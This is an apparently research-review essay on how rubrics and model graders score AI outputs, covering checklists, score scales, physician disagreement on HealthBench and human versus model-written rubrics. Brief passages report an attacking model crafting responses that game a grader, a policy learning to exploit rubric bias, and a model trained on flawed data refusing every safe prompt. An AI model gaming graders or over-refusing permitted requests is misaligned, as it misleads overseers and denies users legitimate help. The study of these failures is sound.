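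Huynh and colleagues compared overall essay scores with scores on separate criteria using Pareto dominance, a cautious rule they chose because the two sets of human ratings covered somewhat different things. For example, the persuasive essay guide told raters to ignore spelling and grammar, but the separate criteria included a score for such conventions. Tau between the two sets of human ratings was 0.591 to 0.681 across the three tasks. GPT-4o's overall and separate scores agreed more closely, at 0.756 to 0.838 with separate calls and the full overall rubric, perhaps because the same model produced both.

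For instruction following, they used the simple ratio, the share of checks that a response met. The same experts gave both the overall scores and the answers to the checks, yet tau between the scores and the ratio was only 0.534. The experts probably cared about some instructions more than others, which an equal-weight ratio cannot reflect.

Some developers instead require a response to pass every check, which makes small errors add up. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good responses pass. Asgari and colleagues saw a more extreme case with a rubric that a model had written for their security reports. With the same verdicts on the individual checks, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed when every check was required, compared with 69.4% when a report could fail one.

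They found a similar effect with RAGTruth, a collection of responses that people had checked for claims unsupported by a source. When the grader applied ten separate checks, it passed 41.2% of the responses that people considered faithful, compared with 75.0% when it read those checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict. One check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, failed about half of the faithful answers to questions. People had accepted a little inference when an answer drew on several passages. A grader giving one verdict could do the same, but the strict rule failed every borderline inference.

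A developer can also have the grader answer the checks and then choose an overall score. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight graders and six ways of generating checklists. They also tried using a checklist only when a grader's repeated judgments disagreed. When graders chose the better of two responses, this selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of grader and checklist method. When they scored single responses from InFoBench, it made no significant difference in any combination. A checklist may help a grader choose between two close responses without helping it score a single response on a scale.

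### The response scale

Splitting a judgment still leaves the question of how a grader should answer each part. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales. The researchers then compared the average human score with the average model score, using an intraclass correlation that also counts differences in severity:

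| Scale | Among people | Among models | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Overall, human-model agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, but only slightly higher than on the 0 to 100 scale. The best scale depended on the task. The 0 to 10 scale worked best for open-ended chatbot answers from MT-Bench, with a correlation of 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0 to 5, and the 0 to 100 scale worked best for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. Scores from Mistral-7B, the weakest grader, also matched human scores best on the 0 to 100 scale.

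These results don't establish that fewer levels are better. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 37 out of 50. Their experiment tested the numbers at the ends of the scale, not how many levels it had. If fewer levels were the reason for the result, 0 to 100 should also have done worse than 0 to 10. The ResearchRubrics comparison of two and three levels had problems of its own.

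The human raters may explain some of the dip on the 0 to 10 scale. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. With only six men, one or two who used the 0 to 10 scale unusually could have caused much of that drop.

Setting a pass mark on a scale with vague criteria is a larger risk. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models score the security reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and passed only reports that received a 5. Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. These differences mostly reflected how readily each model gave a 5. The scale made little difference with the six specific checks. When Sonnet scored each check from 1 to 5 and a 4 was enough to pass, it accepted 95.8% of the correct reports, the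 same share as when it answered "yes" or "no".

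## How much disagreement can rewriting a rubric remove?

Clarifying a rubric removes only the disagreement caused by its vague criteria. Two physicians grading the same medical answer may also disagree because the patient left out an important fact, one of them misread the answer, or they have different views of good care. OpenAI's HealthBench has enough physician verdicts to compare some of these causes.

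### What physicians disagree about

The physicians who worked on HealthBench wrote about ten criteria per conversation, each with a weight between −10 and +10. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. One of them is C31, the criterion about follow-up questions. HealthBench validated its model grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians, who marked these shared criteria as met or unmet for a large set of responses.

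*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) summarises the outcome before giving its own analysis. Macro F1 was 0.709 for GPT-4.1 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians across the benchmark's themes. Two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, as did GPT-4.1 and a physician. That range probably comes from a stricter measure than raw agreement, because the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of all cases.

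By a rough calculation, GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is also about what a second physician would get, although it would look poor against a perfect answer key. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and about 22% of pairs of verdicts differed. Two physicians would therefore both answer "met" on about 66% of the items and both answer "unmet" on about 12%. With one physician's verdicts as the reference for the other's, F1 would be 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "unmet", so macro F1 would be 0.69.

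Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the sources of the disagreement. Their data cover 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. The statistical model treats each verdict as the sum of an overall average, the physician's general leniency, the criterion's general difficulty and a remainder:

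| Source | Share of the variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder, specific to the case | 81.8% |

It mattered little whether a lenient or strict physician graded a response. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion mattered more because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

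The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between responses, as when two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two verdicts differ, here 0.22 / 2 = 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Roughly 23% comes from differences between responses that the physicians agreed about.

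A second analysis dealt with disagreement directly, asking how well the criterion predicts whether physicians will split. It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the measure. Other information didn't help much either:

- No pair of medical specialties differed significantly in its disagreement rate, out of 300 pairs.
- HealthBench's labels for theme and type of criterion left the case-specific remainder almost unchanged.
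- A classifier that used features such as length and wording scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and classifiers that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

Physicians split more often on borderline responses than on clearly good or bad ones. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers measured a response's quality by the share of physicians who passed it.

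### Small shares of variance, larger effects

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the ceiling on agreement, but I think their figures leave more room for improvement. About 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, so whether a given case shows a disagreement depends heavily on chance. Even a criterion that splits physicians 30% of the time will show agreement in most cases, and that randomness appears in the statistics as unexplained variance.

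Take the 3.9% that the criterion explains in the simplest version of the analysis. It implies that the underlying disagreement rates of the criteria have a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{0.039 \times 0.225 \times 0.775} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. A criterion one standard deviation above the average would split physicians about 31% of the time, and one that far below it about 14%. If rewriting could bring the average criterion down to 14%, more than a third of the disagreement would disappear. Some of the difference between criteria surely comes from their subjects, though, and rewording can't change those.

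In a study by Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with a larger share of normative requirements, while the number of words made no significant difference. Three language models classified the requirements within each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, but they often disagreed about which were normative.

The clearest result concerns missing information. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. "Reducible" uncertainty comes from missing context or an ambiguous question, and "irreducible" uncertainty from medicine itself. The disagreement rates were:

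| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement, meaning the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement, were 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty as with none. Irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can apparently agree that a response handles a medical question well even when nobody knows the answer.

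These tags explain only 3.4% of the variance, but the practical effect could be large. If the cases with reducible uncertainty had the same disagreement rate as those with none, the overall rate in the table would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%. This estimate assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, but the cases may differ in other ways, including which of the 34 criteria the physicians applied to them.

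Much of the remedy would be to change the conversation rather than the rubric. Suppose a user asks only, "Is my leftover rice safe?" One rater passes an answer that explains what to do in each case, while another wants the chatbot to ask how long the rice was left out. The developer could add that detail to the question, or the rubric's author could add a rule to the criterion: "If the user hasn't said how long the rice was out, either asking or covering both cases is enough."

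No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, no rubric could bring them close to full agreement.

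### Rewriting the clauses that graders dispute

A developer can test a rewrite directly by running the same model graders on both versions of a rubric. In the main experiment of *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim used disagreement among graders to decide which clauses of a rubric to rewrite. They used human labels only to check the results.

The panel had five graders: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, first split every rubric except HealthBench's 34 criteria into small clauses. The graders then marked every clause on a fifth of the data and explained their verdicts. For each quality that a rubric measured, the editor rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five and never more than half. It saw the graders' explanations and the responses they had disagreed on. If all five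 graders had passed one response and failed another, it could also attach that pair as an example.

Any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the unselected ones. If these edits raised agreement as much, finding the disputed clauses would have added nothing.

The tests covered news summaries (SummEval), HealthBench responses and chatbot replies from USR's Topical-Chat collection. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance and counted a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The experiment took 129,770 requests to the graders. These are the changes produced by rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals:

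| Benchmark | Alpha among graders, compared with the original | Alpha among graders, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

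The measure of agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR. On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control shows that most of the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses. But the graders agreed no more with the experts than before. The interval rules out a large improvement, but not a small change in either direction.

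The other two benchmarks showed no effect that met the preset criteria. The apparent fall in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test of rewriting. Only five of its 34 criteria changed, none of the five gained examples, and they applied to just 15% of the test items. Han and Kim also left out cases in which physicians had tied, so the figure for human agreement excludes many of the most disputed responses.

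Rewriting the disputed clauses gave slightly lower agreement with people than the control did on all three benchmarks (differences of −0.022, −0.007 and −0.012). Every interval included zero, though only just on SummEval. This isn't enough to conclude that the rewriting did harm, but it is a reason for developers not to choose between two rubrics by agreement among graders alone.

In another condition, the editor had no information about the disputes and was told to rewrite the whole rubric once without adding requirements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every benchmark, whereas it dropped sharply when a model expanded the ResearchRubrics criteria.

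Three of the five graders and the editor were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured a reading those graders shared. This can't fully explain the rise in agreement on SummEval, because average kappa among the three small graders from different companies also rose, from 0.578 to 0.654.

### Why the graders' verdicts can't settle the meaning

Suppose five graders apply the criterion "Gives a time limit for keeping rice in the fridge" to 100 answers. They agree with one another and with the human raters on 80. The other 20 answers say "eat it soon", which two graders accept and three reject. The editor can end the dispute by ruling that "soon" counts or that it doesn't:

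| Criterion | Agreement among graders | Agreement with raters who accept "soon" | Agreement with raters who reject "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 88% | 92% |
| Rewritten to accept "soon" | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Rewritten to reject "soon" | 100% | 80% | 100% |

A method without human labels can use only the first column of percentages, where the two rewrites look equally good. The graders' verdicts and explanations would be the same whichever reading the raters held, so analyzing them could not reveal that reading. The editor might guess from the wording or side with the majority of graders, but the majority can be wrong. Over many clauses, the effects of good and bad guesses could cancel out, which would fit the SummEval result.

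Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among graders to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. In the rice example, a few human verdicts on answers that say "soon" might be enough. The guideline author could instead choose a meaning, but then the old human labels would no longer be a fair test of the new rubric.

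### Consensus without alignment

Looking for disputes also misses any clause that all the graders misread in the same way. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a reading shared by models can differ from people's. Three people scored each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages, and five models graded the same answers: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

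The table gives average correlations between pairs of graders or raters:

| Rubric | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

On the last two rubrics, models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but agreement between a model and a person was only 66% and 58% of the agreement between two people. Random error alone would not produce this pattern, because if models and people were measuring the same thing with similar amounts of noise, all three correlations for each rubric would be about equal. On task quality, which asked whether an answer met requirements that a reader could check, the figure was 88%.

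Mukherjee and colleagues describe the difference as an angle. If each grader's scores form an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer, the angle between two arrows depends on the correlation $r$ between the scores:

$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

Perfectly correlated scores have an angle of 0°, and unrelated scores have an angle of 90°. To compare models and people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time and measured that person's scores and each model's scores against the average of the other two people's scores. On linguistic acceptability, the average angle was 75.4° for a model and 64.4° for a person. On task quality, it was 60.7° for a model and 56.4° for a person.

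Adding more graders helps only up to a point. Averaging cancels errors peculiar to each model but keeps whatever the models have in common. If one grader correlates with the human reference at $r$, and graders correlate with one another at $\rho$, the average of $k$ graders should correlate with the reference at about

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,r}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

As the panel grows, this approaches $r/\sqrt{\rho}$. The next table converts the reported angles back to correlations and uses the formula to estimate the limits for very large panels:

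| Rubric | One model | Five models | Limit for models | One person | Limit for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these models, however large, would match even one person on the last two rubrics. They assumed that the gain from each added grader shrinks by a constant factor, but under the averaging formula it shrinks more slowly. A large panel might therefore match one person on linguistic acceptability and do slightly better than one person on hallucinations. It would still fall far short of a large panel of people, and that gap is stronger evidence that the models share a standard of their own than the comparison with one person.

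Human-rated examples helped a little on a second benchmark, which covers health advice in three Indian languages. Correlations with human ratings were low, at 0.184 for a trained 24-billion-parameter model with such examples in its prompt and 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without them.

This study didn't rewrite any rubrics, so it can't show how much better wording would close the gap between agreement among models and agreement with people. The task quality rubric did much better with the same answers, models and people, which suggests that checkable requirements help, but it was the only rubric with such requirements. The models may also know some of the languages less well than the raters do. The gap was large in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu, so it isn't a fixed property of model graders.

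### Dropping criteria, and using human preferences

A developer can also remove a disputed criterion instead of guessing what it means. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently graders can apply each criterion from the number of responses on which they all agree:

$$\hat q = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of responses keeps the estimate conservative when there are few responses. If the graders agree on 18 of 20 responses, $\hat q$ is 19/22 = 0.86. If they agree on 15, it is 16/22 = 0.73. At the strictest setting, the method keeps criteria with a score of at least 0.80.

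On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised kappa between the graders' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Unlike Han and Kim's rewriting, the filter doesn't require anyone to choose between two readings. But the two kappas cover different sets of criteria, and the second set is probably easier. The filter may therefore make the scores more reliable without improving the graders' reading of any criterion.

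Removing criteria to reduce disagreement may leave a rubric that no longer measures everything its author cared about. On one set of financial tasks, the strictest filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. A filter might remove a criterion such as "warns the client about the main legal risk" because it requires judgment, but keep one about formatting. An author could guard against this by checking which subjects the filter removes and rewriting the important criteria with help from people.

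On the legal tasks, consistency among graders also correlated only weakly with human agreement across criteria (0.127). The graders gave positive verdicts 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people, and Chen and colleagues say that filtering does not fully remove this mismatch. The method also needs at least three graders, and it brought no additional gain on HealthBench, where only two were available.

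*PReMISE*, by Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), starts from human preferences instead. A language model takes 1,000 pairs of responses in which people had chosen the better one, extracts criteria that distinguish the two, and merges similar criteria into a rubric of about 20. Some of these criteria distinguish the responses without predicting which one people prefer. For example, two responses may differ in length, but the longer one may be preferred only half the time.

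One of the method's repairs therefore keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher. This raised the graders' accuracy at predicting human choices on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four datasets, three graders and two prompts, but agreement among the graders fell slightly, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499. Other ways of deriving rubrics were about as accurate, at 67.5% to 68.7%. The smallest grader, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

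The other repair deals with responses that earn a high score while violating the criterion's intent. An attacking model writes such responses, and another model checks whether they violate it. The repair then adds limits, such as a maximum score for an answer that invents facts. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha (0.531 before, 0.519 after) and accuracy on human preferences hardly changed. A developer who tracked only agreement among graders would have missed both this improvement and the first repair's better match to human choices.

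### When to keep the disagreement

All these repairs assume that the developer wants one standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that the people who commission labels should decide whether they want one. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a belief written in the guidelines, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines need work. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find offensive needs descriptive ones.

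Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference with 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 20 annotators to each of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

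In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement between annotators, while the short definition removed none. The experiment is much stronger evidence for what a rubric can do than the HealthBench variance figures, because it randomly assigned people to different instructions and compared the results. The finding may not carry over to medicine, since a short post leaves less to interpret than a conversation about someone's symptoms. It also doesn't show that the annotators came to agree with the guidelines, because they may have followed them while privately disagreeing.

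Someone who wants to know which posts people find hateful would lose that information by using the detailed guidelines or by taking a majority vote. If 12 of 20 annotators call a post hateful, the single label "hateful" hides the disagreement of the other eight. For this purpose, a model grader should predict how opinion divides, and a developer should judge it on how well it does so.

Sometimes even a single rater finds more than one verdict reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing such a rater to choose can make a good grader look bad. Suppose ten people judge whether "eat it soon" gives a time limit. Four think it does, and six think either verdict is reasonable but pick "unmet" when they have to choose. The majority label is then "unmet", so a grader that returns "met" is counted as wrong,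 even though all ten people would have accepted "met" and only six would have accepted "unmet".

Adding more raters of the same kind would not fix this, because forced choices don't record who would have accepted the other answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, their full views can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task has an option for every combination of verdicts they might accept. For a yes-or-no criterion, that means adding a third option, such as "maybe", and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. The problem is worst when people and models tend to choose different verdicts on items where both are reasonable.

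They also tested the effect on the choice of a grader, using public ratings of toxic comments and five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out best in the usual comparison with majority labels. But some raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" might also have accepted "toxic". If this was true of none of those ratings, Sonnet was still the best choice. If it was true of 30% of them, Sonnet would have matched people's decisions about which comments to block only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

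The 30% is an assumption, because the original raters could not give both answers. A developer can measure the true share by asking a few raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of grader more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per item with a fully specified set of options worked as well as three ratings per item without such a set.

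## Whose judgment does a rubric encode?

Extra ratings reduce errors that vary between raters, but they can't correct an error in the rubric, because every rater reads the same text. Suppose the rice rubric's author likes cheerful answers and adds a criterion that rewards a cheerful tone. That criterion raises the score of every cheerful answer, whoever grades it, while a single rater with the same taste would distort only the scores she gave.

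### Bias in the rubric, noise among raters

Suppose a response deserves the score $t$ by the standard the developer wants. The rubric shifts every rater's score by a bias $b$, and each rater also makes a personal error that is zero on average and has a standard deviation of $s$. If the personal errors are independent, the average score $\bar{x}$ of $n$ raters has an expected squared error of

$$E[(\bar{x} - t)^2] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

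The personal errors partly cancel, so their share shrinks as $n$ grows. The bias is the same in every score and doesn't shrink. For $b = 0.3$ and $s = 1$, the formula gives:

| Raters | From the rubric | From the raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The rubric's bias hardly matters with one rater. With 25 raters, halving the bias would lower the total to 0.0625, while adding 975 more raters would lower it only to 0.091.

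Running a model grader many times has the same limit, because repetition averages out only the variation between runs. In training, the grader may apply the biased criterion to millions of responses, and the policy can learn to exploit the bias.

A bias that shifts every response's score equally leaves their ranking unchanged. The cheerful-tone criterion is worse because it raises the scores of only some responses.

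As with the panels of models, errors that raters share don't average out either. If the raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the second term becomes $s^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$. Even a correlation of 0.1 therefore keeps the total above 0.19, however many raters the developer hires.

### The marks that authors leave

Some of the best evidence that authors pass on their habits comes from people who wrote questions rather than graded answers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of test questions that crowd workers wrote after reading instructions with a few examples. For one dataset, MC-TACO, all three examples about the duration of events used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the duration questions in the test set. On average, a single word pattern covered 73% of a dataset's examples and about 60% of the questions workers wrote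 for it.

Some of this overlap would occur anyway, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To measure the effect of the examples, Parmar and colleagues asked ten participants to write questions with and without them. The examples raised the share of "how long" questions from 38% to 68%. On a second task, the share of questions that used the examples' wording to ask for a name rose from 8% to 32%.

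The test was small, and people have more freedom when writing questions than when grading answers, so the effect on graders may be weaker. Even a weaker effect would add to the risk that a reader treats a criterion's examples as a complete list.

Definitions can greatly change the scores that model graders give. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), language models placed political actors on scales, first given only the meanings of the two ends and then given full definitions. One model placed Likud, an Israeli party, at +4 on a scale of liberal democracy because it treated holding elections as commitment to liberal democracy. It moved the party to −3 when the definition also covered how a party uses power.

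The definitions also brought the models closer together. The correlation between Gemini's and Grok's scores rose from 0.81 to 0.89, and the average gap fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points. But a definition based on elections alone might have produced similar agreement around a very different score for Likud, as with the two readings of "eat it soon". The round without definitions is useful because it measures how much the author's text changed the scores, and any developer could add one.

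Authors also choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed a study in which three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays. School students had written six of them, and four language models had written the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria and 100 points, and the models' essays scored far higher:

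| Criterion | Maximum | Students' essays | Models' essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| All 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded scores. The first two criteria, both about formal correctness, account for 44.7% of the gap. The rubric also gives half its points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official framework it adapts.

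The weights affected the size and makeup of the models' lead over the students, but they didn't create it. When Park and Han gave all 16 criteria equal weight, the students' essays still came last, and the gap grew to about 21 points. The four criteria that favour the students together carry 30 of the 100 points. Based on the published differences, they would have to carry about two thirds of the points to reverse the result.

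Other choices may have mattered more. The study used one standard for every school level, and the gap was 24.75 points for elementary school but only 8.63 for high school. With two student essays per level, that trend is only suggestive. The three readers had also helped write the rubric, after an earlier round in which they learned which essays came from models. They then guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it, so their ideas about how models write could have influenced both the rubric and the scores.

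Even with the rubric, readers disagreed on how natural the Korean phrasing was. One scored all four models above the students on average, while another scored all four below.

### When the guidelines leave a gap

Leaving more to the raters is a risky way to limit the rubric author's influence. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm. Some preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Those annotators had filled a gap in the guidelines with a local habit. Adding more annotators with the same habit would have made the rankings more consistent but no better. A short rule about the user's location might have solved the problem.

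A second gap in the guidelines did more damage, although it didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They told annotators to collect diverse responses to each prompt, but not how many safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third did, and the model trained on these data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. To repair the data, Mu and colleagues replaced one response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

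The researchers' longer-term answer was to write detailed rules and have a model grader apply them during training. This moves much of the judgment from the annotators to the people who write the policy. The researchers adjusted the grader's prompts using 518 responses they had labelled, and the largest grader matched 93.6% of their labels on average. That is good evidence that the grader followed the researchers' reading of the rules, but it can't show whether the rules were right for users.

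*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, much as others distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, supply evidence, or have authority of their own. Designers can simply overrule annotators who are only extending the designers' judgment. But if annotators are supplying evidence about what their community believes, a surprising verdict may be a reason to change the rubric.

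Even very long guidelines leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's Model Spec is a detailed public document on how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied with it. The responses were from OpenAI's models, to prompts that forced a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and protecting a business.

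Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided it. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements. Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. In another case, about how banks assess loans, Claude was more lenient than o3, which criticized the response for having no disclaimer about financial advice.

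These graders differed in more than strictness. If the agreement figures treat each verdict as flagged or not flagged, Claude flagged and o3 passed about 22.5% of the responses, while o3 flagged and Claude passed about 10%. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights.

The document itself sometimes made compliance difficult, because its instructions to assume good intentions and to avoid certain risks can conflict when a request is borderline. On the prompts where OpenAI's five models differed most, the majority of graders flagged all five responses 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the prompts where the models differed least. When principles conflict, a grader has to decide which matters more, and its decision probably reflects its training.

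The prompts were deliberately hard, so ordinary requests should produce less disagreement. The study also had no human graders for comparison, and people might disagree just as much. Still, a developer who replaces one model grader with another may change the grading standard without changing the rubric.

### Human and model authors

A model can write the rubric as well as apply it. *RubricBench* tests how much this matters with 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Each pair has a human-written rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, asked model judges to choose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had generated and with the human one. The table gives the share of choices that matched the human preference for four of the seven judges:

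| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with generated ones, by 22 to 28 points and usually by about 27. Without a rubric, some judges did worse than chance because the benchmark is weighted towards misleading pairs, such as those in which the worse response is longer or better formatted.

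Sampling more generated rubrics did little to improve accuracy. With 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. The bias formula predicts this result if a model's drafts share the same blind spots. However, increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

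In one example, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to identify the missing information, ask for it and avoid a calculation based on guesses. The model-generated rubric missed these requirements and checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate.

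Zhang, Zhou and colleagues treat the second verdict as a failure, and the human raters preferred the question. But some users might want both the question and a rough figure, clearly labelled as an assumption. A rule against any such calculation reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the rubric, even though it looks like a simple yes-or-no check.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with human preferences, and human authors are more likely to share the standards of the people who chose the responses, so it isn't surprising that they do better. The human rubrics also went through two independent drafts, a senior reviewer and further checks, so the comparison is partly between a careful process and a quick one. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics, but some of them may be valid requirements that the human authors missed.

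Changing the model that writes the rubric may also change the standard. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that models could write sensible criteria and apply them, but that their approach to evaluation, though consistent within each model, varied between models.

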